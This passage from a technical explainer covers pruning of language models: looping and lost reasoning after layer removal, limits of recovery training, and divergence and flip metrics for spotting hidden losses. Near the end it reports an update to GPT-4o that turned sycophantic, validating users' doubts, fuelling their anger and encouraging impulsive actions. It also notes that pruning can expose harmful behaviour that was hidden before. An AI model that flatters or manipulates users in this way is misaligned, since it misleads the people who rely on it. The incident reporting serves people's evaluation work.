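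Some of the pruned models got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted a text as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the share of looping texts rose from 10% to 40% after ShortGPT removed one layer, and to 100% after it removed two. But LaCo, which merges neighbouring layers, made reasoning worse without increasing looping. The share was 3% after the loss of one layer and 10% after two. That fits what Shrestha and colleagues found for single layers, where the text could be fluent even when the calculations were wrong.

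Penalising repetition didn't help. When Wang and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B for reusing tokens, its average AIME24 score with one layer missing fell from 48% to 12% at the strongest setting. This isn't surprising, because a mathematical argument has to repeat its symbols and numbers.

### Does it matter what the developer removes?

Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, repeated the experiment on the same two models and also tested removing single weights scattered through the model. They confirmed that removing layers does harm, but removing single weights gave a very different result. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens, averaged over three runs. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions.

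| What was removed | Share of parameters | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| One layer | 2.7% | 41.1% | 54.0% |
| Two layers | 5.5% | 13.3% | 42.1% |
| Smallest weights | 5.5% | 58.0% | 60.6% |
| Lowest Wanda scores | 5.5% | 61.0% | 61.9% |
| Lowest Wanda scores | 20% | 56.7% | 59.3% |

Removing two layers lowered the AIME24 score by 44 points, while zeroing the same number of scattered weights caused no measurable drop. Magnitude pruning and Wanda zero the weights that seem to contribute least, whereas deleting a layer also removes its important weights.

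Scores can fall even when the questions provide answer options. Each GPQA Diamond question has four options, yet removing two layers lowered the model's score by almost 17 points. In this test the model reasoned in writing before it chose, so what a model has to write before answering may matter as much as whether it is given options.

Monjur and colleagues also argue that light pruning can improve reasoning, but their evidence is thin. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the rise from 57.8% to 61.0% amounts to one more problem solved. The scores at different reasoning limits are also odd. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 43.3% with 512, 2,048 and 4,096 reasoning tokens, and one pruned version scored 63.3% with only 512. A 512-token limit should have lowered scores if it had really restricted the reasoning. On a third model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for reasoning, Wanda at 20% lowered AIME24 from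 46% to 41% and GPQA Diamond from 47% to 41%.

The pruning method still matters at these light cuts. On MATH500, s1.1-7B scored 81.1% after Wanda removed 20% of its weights but 63.6% after magnitude pruning removed the same share. Distributing the cut unevenly, with more weights removed from layers where this seemed to do less harm, raised the magnitude-pruned model's score to about 80%.

The reassuring results are of limited use to someone who needs a smaller model, because scattered zeros save no memory. Monjur and colleagues also didn't test 50% sparsity, the level at which Qwen3-8B lost so many written answers in Swahili. Heavier pruning probably harms reasoning more. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* found that pruning reduces the performance of reasoning models more than it reduces performance on typical language tasks. Some pruned models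 became slower because they wrote more reasoning, and their results were still worse.

That paper traces part of the loss to calibration. Standard methods are designed to preserve what the model computes while it reads a text, but most of a reasoning model's computation happens on text it generates itself. The paper proposes including the model's own reasoning in the calibration.

### How many attempts does a right answer take?

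Wang and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, which leaves open whether the pruned models could no longer solve the problems or solved them only very rarely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, drew up to 2,048 answers per problem. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If $c_q$ of $n$ sampled answers to problem $q$ are right, the estimate is

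$$\text{coverage}(k) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_q}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right],$$

where $Q$ is the set of problems. The fraction on the right is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With $k = 1$ the formula gives ordinary accuracy. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts adds almost nothing to accuracy, but the model has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts.

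Researchers removed experts, narrowed the feed-forward blocks or deleted layers, without any further training. After losing half its experts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept 92.8% of its original accuracy and 100.6% of its coverage (the share of problems it solved at least once in repeated attempts), averaged over two mathematics and two programming tests. GLM-4.7-Flash kept only 75.8% of its accuracy but 100.4% of its coverage. Both models gave right answers less often, but the share of problems they solved at least once hadn't fallen.

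The table shows how a heavier cut affected Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. The third and fourth columns show what it took to reach 90% of the intact model's coverage.

| Experts removed | Of the 29 problems that the intact model solved, still solved | Attempts needed | Tokens needed, relative to the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 20 | 1 |
| 50% | 29 | 22 | 1.12 |
| 80% | 26 | 1,319 | 59.63 |

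With 80% of its experts removed, the model still solved 26 of the 29 problems at least once in 2,048 attempts, a loss of about a tenth. But it needed about 66 times as many attempts to find a right answer. Its answers were about 10% shorter, so a developer who tracked only answer length would have seen an improvement.

Coverage with so many attempts can also overstate what a model can do. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 2,048 random guesses in that range would have an 87% chance of including the right one. Pruned models don't guess that evenly, but a lucky number at the end of a faulty argument would still count as a success. Song and Zheng acknowledge that the marking software can pass an answer whose derivation is invalid. Luck matters less in the programming tests, which require a working program.

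One group of 14 programming problems shows demotion clearly, without that weakness. The intact Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved these problems in every attempt. After the researchers narrowed its feed-forward blocks by 30%, the model still solved each problem at least once, but only 30% of its attempts succeeded. Just 2% of the outputs reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, so few failures came from answers that were too long. Here, too, a test that checks only whether the model can ever solve a problem would show no loss, although most users would receive a wrong program.

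How much coverage a model kept depended heavily on the kind of cut. Removing half the experts left Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 18.54 billion parameters and all of its average coverage. Halving the width of its feed-forward blocks left it with 18.49 billion parameters and 48% of its coverage, and deleting half the layers left 9%. The first two cuts leave models of almost the same size, but narrowing the blocks also reduces the computation per token, while removing experts doesn't, because the model still uses the same number of them for each token. The advantage of removing experts also varies between models, since Gemma-4-26B-A4B began to lose coverage at lighter cuts.

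In the Swahili results, ten samples recovered most of the answers that greedy decoding missed, so those answers had become only slightly less likely. After heavy expert pruning, some right answers were so rare that users of almost any product would never see them. When Song and Zheng deleted 60% of the layers, the model solved no AIME problem in 512 attempts. The loss is a matter of degree, ranging from a right answer that is just no longer the most likely one to a right answer that never appears. No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model will never produce the answer.

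*Fewer Weights, More Problems* shows that pruning can also expose harmful behaviour in a model that appeared harmless before.

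## Does further training restore what was lost?

Most of the pruned models described so far had no training after the cut. A developer who has the resources usually trains the shortened model further, and this recovery training repairs much of the damage. The extent of the repair depends on the size and kind of cut, the training text and the training budget.

### What recovery training rewards

The simplest method is to train the pruned model on ordinary instruction data, which consists of prompts with ready-made answers. Training adjusts the remaining weights to make those answers more probable. Alternatively, the developer can use the unpruned model to generate the answers. This is a simple form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. A fuller form trains the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, including tokens that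 don't appear in the teacher's answer.

Whichever method the developer picks, the training loss is an average over the training text. Let $q_k$ be the share of that text that exercises ability $k$, $L_k$ the loss on that share, and $g_k$ the gradient of $L_k$, which is the direction in weight space that raises it fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on ability $j$ by about

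$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\Big(q_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \ne j} q_k\, g_j \cdot g_k\Big).$$

The term with $q_j$ always lowers the loss, but it is zero if the training text never uses ability $j$. The sum is the side effect of training on everything else, which can help or harm. For example, training on English text may repair Swahili if both languages depend on the same damaged component, but it makes Swahili worse if it reuses neurons that still served Swahili. An ability missing from both the training text and the tests may therefore come back, but nothing ensures this. Rare abilities are only slightly better off, since an ability that one prompt in 10,000 needs gets about nine examples in a set of 90,000 prompts.

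Fine-tuning a pruned model may restore the ability it targets more fully than others. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), a Llama-2 7B model with half its weights zeroed scored 36.5% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on that benchmark, while the unpruned model with the same fine-tuning scored 37.3%. The gap was larger on ARC-Challenge, which the fine-tuning didn't target, at 36.7% against 41.5%. This comparison doesn't prove the point, because it covers only one model and the ARC-Challenge gap is little more than two standard errors.

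### Recovery after losing a quarter of the layers

Shrestha and colleagues removed about 25% of the layers from four models, then trained the pruned models on one of two instruction datasets, Alpaca (about 50,000 prompts) or Dolci (about 90,000). They used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, to fit the work on one GPU. The table shows the percentage of its original scores that Llama-3.1-8B kept after losing the layers that changed the residual stream least.

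| Prompts and answers | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ (code) | XSUM | Mean of the four written tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, ready-made answers | 65.5 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 12.8 | 6.2 | 21.3 |
| Alpaca, answers by the unpruned model | 91.4 | 72.4 | 41.2 | 48.1 | 86.0 | 61.9 |
| Dolci, ready-made answers | 87.8 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 30.8 | 6.8 | 32.2 |
| Dolci, answers by the unpruned model | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 | 63.4 |

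The first two rows use the same prompts, but replacing the answers raised the summary score from 6% to 86% of the original. The form of the summaries probably explains much of this increase, since ready-made answers also teach the model someone else's style.

Even after training on the better answers, Llama kept about 90% of its multiple-choice performance but only 63.4% of its performance on written tasks. After training on the unpruned model's answers to Dolci, the other three models kept between 26% and 53% of their performance on written tasks, depending on the model and which layers it had lost.

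These percentages don't correct for guessing, which makes the contrast look a little larger than it is. A model that guessed at every multiple-choice question would still "keep" about 52% of Llama's average. If we count only the part of each score above the guessing level, the recovered Llama kept about 84%, which is still far more than 63.4%.

Removing fewer layers left less damage to repair. With the same layer-selection rule and the same training, Llama kept 86% of its written performance after losing two layers, 80% after three and 70% after six.

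Training also did not fully restore the simplest arithmetic. On the single-digit sums described earlier, the pruned Llama scored about 50% after training, compared with 60% before pruning.

### Training on the benchmark's own kind of problem

General instruction data might contain too little mathematics to restore performance on GSM8K, so Shrestha and colleagues ran a test that should have favoured recovery. Each unpruned model wrote eight answers to every GSM8K training problem, which gave 59,784 examples. They then trained all the remaining weights of the pruned models on 90% of these examples for two passes, using three GPUs.

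| Model | Layers removed | GSM8K, unpruned | Pruned, before training | Pruned, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

Llama and Qwen recover substantially, but gaps of 28 and 24 points remain on the kind of problem they were trained on.

Other results in the same paper show that these figures are not a ceiling. Llama scored 60.1% on GSM8K after the less resource-intensive QLoRA training on Dolci, almost nine points more than after full training on GSM8K answers. The supposedly favourable test was less effective for this model, perhaps because about 7,500 problems are too narrow a training set. Mistral also did better with a different method. A version with seven layers removed reached 28.5% after training on Dolci followed by reinforcement learning, which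 rewarded correct final answers on GSM8K, although its score fell sharply when the reinforcement learning continued for too long. Adding reinforcement learning to Qwen's training raised its score only from 33% to 42% of the original.

### Minitron after 94 billion tokens

Even far more computing power does not seem to close the gap, based on a public model that Shrestha and colleagues examined. NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and distilling the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After further training on Dolci prompts with self-generated answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which Shrestha and colleagues put at 49% and 34% of the original performance. It also remained well below the original's 58% on the single-digit sums.

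They call this evidence only suggestive. Minitron lost twice the share of layers that their own models did, and NVIDIA used different data and a different method of choosing which layers to remove. The public version also had no further training after distillation. NVIDIA's developers reported stronger results after adding training on mathematics and code, instruction tuning and preference training.

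Von Rad and colleagues also tested the same model without the extra Dolci training. It scored 60.9% on MMLU, almost the same as the original's 61.4%, but only 30.0% on GSM8K, where the original scored 76.8%. On a version of MMLU in 14 languages, it scored 42.8%, compared with the original's 56.0%. Their original was instruction-tuned and Minitron wasn't, so pruning can't account for all of these losses. NVIDIA made a more comparable model by narrowing the layers instead of removing some of them, reaching about the same size, and then distilling it in the same way. That model scored 51.6% on GSM8K, well above the depth-pruned version, and 58.0% on MMLU, slightly below it. The choice between removing layers and narrowing them therefore made a large difference to written mathematics, even after very long retraining. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that distilling the depth-pruned version took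 140 hours on hardware with 20,480 GB of GPU memory, equivalent to 256 GPUs of 80 GB each.

### Larger budgets and better training

Several newer projects recovered more. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) narrowed the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-8B, then trained the smaller model on its teacher's answers and later on its own answers. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a reasoning model cut from 12 billion parameters to 9 billion. In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) shrank a 24-billion-parameter model in stages to 14, 8 and 3 billion.

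| Original model | What the developers removed | Training after the cut | Result, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Minitron) | half the layers | about 94 billion tokens | GSM8K: 76.8 to 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% of parameters, all from feed-forward blocks | teacher's answers, then its own | AIME 2024–2026: 61.4 to 48.5 |
| Nemotron 12B | 6 of 62 layers, plus some width | about 136 billion tokens, then preference training and reinforcement learning | "comparable" on most benchmarks, according to NVIDIA |
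| Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | about 42% of parameters | 1 to 3 trillion tokens per model | MATH: 55.8 to 67.6 |

The rise in the last row mixes recovery with new learning, so it doesn't show that a trillion tokens more than repaired the damage. The training text was new, and Liu and colleagues found that using an instruction-tuned teacher particularly improved mathematics. Other abilities stayed below the parent's level. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, scores fell from 79.3% to 74.9%, 68.1% and 59.2% as the models shrank. On MathVista, which asks mathematical questions about images, they fell from 51.3% to 43.6%, 35.7% and 23.3%.

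Nemotron lost only a tenth of its layers, so its good result doesn't contradict the Minitron one. NVIDIA also tried deeper cuts. After 6 billion tokens of distillation, average reasoning accuracy was 51.5% with 56 layers left, 47.4% with 54 and 44.9% with 52, so NVIDIA kept 56 layers.

The Nemotron recipe also shows that recovery closely follows what developers measure. The developers included about 25 billion tokens of texts 49,152 tokens long, and *Nemotron Elastic* (2025), on a related family of models, calls training at that length critical for keeping reasoning in compressed models. Later, reinforcement learning improved instruction following but lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so the developers repaired the loss with another short round of distillation. Training on human preferences then lowered scores on other benchmarks, which they repaired by averaging the weights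 of two versions of the model. Each repair came after someone saw a drop on a benchmark, so an ability outside the test suite could have dropped at the same stages without prompting any repair.

### Why damage persists in the same places

A student model trained only on its teacher's answers learns to continue good text, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write an answer while the teacher assesses each next-token prediction. Jiang and colleagues point out that once the student has started to repeat itself, the teacher may also predict more repetition and so fail to correct it.

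They also measured how far the pruned model's probabilities had moved from the teacher's on each token of a set of teacher-written answers. The worst-affected fifth of the tokens accounted for about 82% of the total divergence. With ordinary Wanda pruning, divergence on those tokens had fallen by 70% after both stages of training, but they still accounted for 69% of what remained.

Before recovery training starts, ReCal prunes a trial version of the model, finds the tokens that pruning damages most, and gives them more weight when it scores the intact model's components. Among models of the same size with the same recovery training, accuracy on AIME ranged from 12.4% to 48.5% across pruning methods, and ReCal scored highest. ReCal also calibrated on the teacher's answers, while the other methods used prompts, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain. When Jiang and colleagues added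 ReCal to four pruning methods on two models, mathematics scores improved in seven of the eight cases, but instruction-following scores fell in all eight.

Some of the remaining loss occurs even when the model reasons correctly. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that moderately pruned reasoning models often reach the right answer and then loop until they run out of tokens. Its method recovers part of the accuracy without retraining by steering the model's internal vectors towards stopping. The pruned models could still produce these answers, like those recovered by sampling or a single solved example.

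### Unrecoverable, or not recovered at that cost?

An ability is unrecoverable in principle only if no setting of the remaining weights could produce it. None of these experiments shows that, and Shrestha and colleagues say they don't claim recovery is impossible. Yin and colleagues claim that removing small weights does irreversible harm, but their evidence is also limited to the training they tried.

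One way to test whether a pruned model is too small to regain an ability is to check whether another model of similar size has it. Llama without eight layers still has 24 layers and about 6.3 billion parameters. The smallest Ministral model has 26 layers and about half as many parameters, yet it scored 60.1% on MATH, whose problems are harder than those in GSM8K, so size is very unlikely to be what keeps the pruned Llama at 51.5% or 60.1% on GSM8K. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral fell short of its 24-billion-parameter parent, but Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, scored 78.8% in the same evaluation, almost as high as the parent. A network of any given size can hold only so many facts, but the 14-billion-parameter Ministral probably hadn't reached its limit.

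*Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared pruned networks with networks of the same shape trained from scratch. The researchers trained their own model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half its layers, and retrained it on 50 billion more. On eight mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, the pruned model averaged 64.4%. A network trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens averaged 60.7%, and one trained on all 250 billion averaged 66.2%. The pruned model had therefore kept something useful from the original, but it still scored below what a network of its shape can reach. When the researchers used Wanda to zero scattered weights instead of removing layers, the pruned model scored slightly higher than a network trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens, 68.1% to 67.2%. They didn't test written reasoning, so the results may not hold for GSM8K.

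More training has diminishing returns. *TraceNAS* (2026) cut Llama-2 7B to 2.7 billion parameters and retrained it on 10, 20 and 50 billion tokens. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 60.7% to 62.8% and then only to 63.1%, still seven points below the original. The experiment used one training recipe and one collection of text, so the slowdown may reflect a lack of suitable examples rather than a limit on what the smaller model can learn.

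An ability that nobody has thought to test is hard to restore. The pruned network may have room for it, and the unpruned model can still supply examples, but the developer has to know which ability to ask for. Distilling on very broad text partly avoids this problem, but the rarer the ability, the more tokens this takes. If the developer has discarded the original model, the examples have to come from elsewhere, and there may be no other source for knowledge that existed only in its weights.

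## How can hidden losses be found before a pruned model is used?

A developer who prunes a model usually still has the original, which makes a pruned model easier to check than a new one. The developer can run both models on the same text and record where their predictions differ, without needing a set of correct answers. The text can be customer emails, Swahili news or Welsh contracts, even if no benchmark covers those subjects.

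Agreement with the original model is an imperfect measure of quality, because a pruned model that corrects one of the original's mistakes will disagree with it on that answer. But agreement is a sensible goal for a model that is meant to replace the original. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should therefore use *distance metrics*, which measure how much a compressed model differs from the original, as well as *capability metrics* such as accuracy.

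### Flips, total variation and KL divergence

For one position in a text, let $p_v$ be the probability that the original gives to token $v$ as the next token, and $q_v$ the probability that the pruned model gives it. There is a *flip* at that position if the two models have different most probable tokens:

$$\arg\max_v p_v \neq \arg\max_v q_v.$$

The other two measures compare the whole lists of probabilities. They are the *total variation* and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

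$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac12 \sum_v |p_v - q_v|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL divergence is also 0 when the two lists of probabilities are identical, but it has no upper limit and is harder to interpret.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The table compares two pruned models with the original.

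| | Original | Pruned model A | Pruned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 50% | 42% | 70% |
| Sydney | 40% | 47% | 20% |
| Melbourne | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Flip | – | yes | no |
| Total variation | – | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence | – | 0.013 | 0.109 |

For model A, the total variation is $\frac12(0.08 + 0.07 + 0.01) = 0.08$, and the KL divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.50}{0.42} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.40}{0.47} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.10}{0.11} \approx 0.013.$$

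Model A's predictions changed less than model B's by both measures, but model A now gives the wrong answer, while model B has become more confident in the right one. At a single position, a developer can't tell from either measure whether the answer changed or whether the change was an improvement. The measures become useful when averaged over thousands of positions. To compute these averages, the developer runs the original and pruned models on the same text and compares their predictions for each next token, without having either model generate text.

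### Stable accuracy, changed answers

Dutta and colleagues introduced flips as a metric for compressed language models. A flip is a whole test answer, rather than a single token, that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their multiple-choice figures by a further 20% to 40%.

"Accuracy Is Not All You Need" mainly tested quantization. Six quantization schemes changed average accuracy on seven benchmarks by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. The paper also reports a smaller set of pruning tests on Llama-2 13B. As more of the last layers were removed, MMLU accuracy changed little, but flips rose almost linearly. Flips also rose steadily as more weights were zeroed with Wanda.

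The number of answers corrected nearly equals the number lost, which is surprising because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a changed answer has more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. The gap tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. On MMLU, one 4-bit quantization scheme changed 5.0% of Llama-2 70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

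Their explanation accounts for most of the balance, but not all. Suppose a model with those rates originally answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become right, as chance would suggest with four options, it gains about 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 4.8% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. An exact balance would require more than half of the changed wrong answers to become right.

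Perplexity has the same weakness. If pruning changes the probabilities a model gives two correct tokens from 0.2 each to 0.4 and 0.1, its perplexity on those tokens stays at 5.

To see whether these flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues tested the compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Models with many flips wrote significantly worse answers. This is evidence that changed multiple-choice answers can accompany worse writing, but the test is small and depends on another language model's grades.

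### Which divergence predicts changed decisions?

Reports on compressed models often give a KL divergence without the number of decision flips. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studies how to convert one into the other. It compares 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals on five collections of text. The nine methods of altering the models include magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT, layer removal, quantization and random noise.

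The share of next-token decisions that flipped was close to the average total variation. The median ratio of that share to the average total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore suggests that about 4.2% of decisions flipped, with a likely range of 3.6% to 5.2%.

KL divergence is harder to interpret. If pruning shifts the logits by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the gap between the two leading tokens changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but KL grows with $\varepsilon^2$. The number of flips, where the most likely token changes, therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL. For a given model and kind of text, the square root of KL predicts flips well, but the ratio between the two varied fourfold across models and texts.

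The variation comes mostly from whether the square root is taken before or after averaging. Reports give KL already averaged over all tokens, so a reader can take the root only afterwards. Suppose two texts have 100 tokens each. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01. In the second, four tokens have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01, and the root of that average is 0.1. Taking the root at each token before averaging gives 0.1 for the first text and 0.02 for the second. In Felicio's data, the share of decisions that flip is about half the average of the per-token roots, which would give about 5% in the first text and 1% in the second. Mathematics problems resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

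Comparing KL divergence across two reports can mislead a developer. Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from different models and were measured on different texts, the one with the lower KL divergence had changed more decisions in 11% of pairs. Total variation ranked the two copies wrongly in 1% of these pairs. When both copies came from the same model and were measured on the same text, KL divergence ranked them wrongly in only 0.2% of pairs.

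Computer code was the main exception. Felicio recorded predictions in advance and tested them on Python programs. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight of the original models. Each of three predictions about KL, however, failed for at least half of the models. In a second test with three new models, the ratio on code fell slightly below the expected range for Granite-3.3-8B, at 0.987, and further below it for Mistral-Nemo-12B, at 0.91. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, a developer who read total variation as a flip rate would overestimate the flips by about 10%.

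Layer removal may be a more serious exception for pruning. In Felicio's data it departed only slightly from the other methods. But *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) found a large departure in Laya, a model with 421 million parameters and 28 layers that chooses among named options instead of writing text. After its top eight layers were deleted, total variation averaged 0.61, yet only 2.4% of its choices changed. The deletion made the model much less confident, usually without changing which option it preferred. Total variation did track flips when the weights were rounded.

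A developer who has both models can skip the conversion and count flips directly, which takes no more computation than calculating a divergence. Total variation is mainly useful for interpreting someone else's report.

### What agreement cannot show

These measures count harmless changes in a model's decisions along with changes that ruin an answer. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

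Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, examined the same problem in 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, KL had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of test results that changed, but no significant correlation with the average score. The second finding is partly a result of how they chose the group, because they set its boundary where the correlation with the score stopped being significant. The 0.94 correlation doesn't have this problem, and it shows that KL measured the amount of change. Among the more damaged versions, higher KL predicted lower scores, with a correlation of −0.80. They studied only quantization, so heavily pruned models may behave differently.

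A flip rate is an average, so like accuracy, it can hide the loss of a rare ability. It also covers only the text used in the comparison. When Khan and Tiwari deleted six of Laya's layers, 0.9% of its choices changed on questions like those in its training data, and 9.1% changed on questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. But the intact model got only 37% of the benchmark questions right, so many of its choices there were near-ties that any disturbance could reverse. With eight layers deleted, 53 choices on the benchmark questions went from right to wrong and 57 from wrong to right, so accuracy did not fall.

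Finally, the token-by-token comparison misses errors that build up. Both models read the same text at every position, so the pruned model never has to continue from its own mistakes. A low flip rate on that text doesn't show that the model can finish a long proof.

### When routine evaluations miss a decline

Developers' incident reports describe models that got worse in use while the usual evaluations looked normal. The cases below show that the checks a developer of a pruned model would probably rely on can miss a decline. Pruning caused none of these cases, so they don't show how often pruned models fail.

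In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evaluations before release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The problem came from further training. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, might have caused it together. Restoring the previous version took OpenAI about 24 hours.

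Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, a misconfiguration sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug could discard the most probable token. The server fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model when it began on 5 August, and 16% in its worst hour on 31 August. The company tested changes on benchmarks and released them to small groups first, but its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A final score can then stay the same even though the answers contain more errors.

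Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code, the company's programming tool, worse in March and April 2026. The changes affected the software around the models, not their weights, and Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. One fault deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test because few of them covered that situation. Another change was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline, but when Anthropic removed the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

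Some published models have no recorded test at all. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ran 305 model files, 291 of them quantized, from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. On 164 programming tasks, six of the files solved none and a seventh solved six. All seven produced text at normal speed, so nobody would have noticed the problem without reading the answers. Patodiya investigated five of these failures and found that they were caused by rounding to very few bits without a calibration sample. A test of 15 tasks, which took about half a minute per file, found all seven. Such a test can detect a broken model, but it is far too small to detect the loss of one ability.

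### A checking procedure

The eight steps below draw on the evidence in the earlier sections and on these incidents. The evidence supports individual steps but not the procedure as a whole, so the order and the decision to use all eight are matters of judgement.

1. List what the model must do and must not do, before pruning it. The list should name the languages, subjects, answer formats and answer lengths that users need, as well as rare requests where a mistake would be costly. It should also name forbidden behaviours, such as giving dangerous instructions, since pruning can expose behaviour that the original did not show. This step rests mostly on judgement. The GPT-4o incident shows why an unlisted behaviour can go untested, but nobody can prove that a list is complete.

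2. Keep the test data apart from the calibration data. A developer who tries several pruned versions also needs a third set of data to choose among them, because the winner's score on that set will be partly luck. It helps to divide the data by source or by document, so that neighbouring passages don't end up in different sets. The test data should include text unlike the calibration text. There is good evidence for this step, including the Llama model that predicted Wikipedia well after pruning but was reduced to near guessing on MMLU.

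3. Run the original and the pruned model on the same items, with multiple-choice scoring and with open generation. The prompts, software and decoding settings should be the same for both. It is worth running the original against itself first, because a different batch size or software version can also change answers. Khan and Tiwari found no changes among 2,294 decisions when they varied the batch size and order, but they cite another study in which such differences changed up to 0.92%. The case for using both formats is strong, since Wen and colleagues found large losses in written answers that multiple-choice scores hid. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, adds an example about bias. Quantized models still chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, yet about a quarter of their open answers contained stereotypes. That rate hardly changed with the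 degree of compression, so the example shows a gap between the formats and not damage from compression. Ferrara also argues that an evaluation is valid only for the exact version tested. If a developer prunes a model and then quantizes it, the tests should use the final file.

4. Report the results separately for each language, subject and level of difficulty. The Swahili results support this directly, as do the studies of images and X-rays. The original's confidence can serve as a rough measure of difficulty when there are no labels. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, averaged over six kinds of compression, 23.4% of choices changed in the fifth of items where the original was least confident, compared with 2.6% in the most confident fifth. Each group needs enough items of its own, because a handful of correct answers proves little about a rare ability. Which groups to define is again a judgement.

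5. Count losses separately from gains. Nikolić and colleagues make this distinction for quantized models, and it follows from arithmetic that a net score cannot replace it. Separate counts also make a test more sensitive. Suppose a pruned model loses 20 right answers out of 1,000 and gains 5. The score falls by 1.5 points, about as much as the choice of questions could move it by chance. But if losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The number of losses to accept depends on their consequences, so a developer might tolerate ten clumsy summaries but not one wrong medicine dose.

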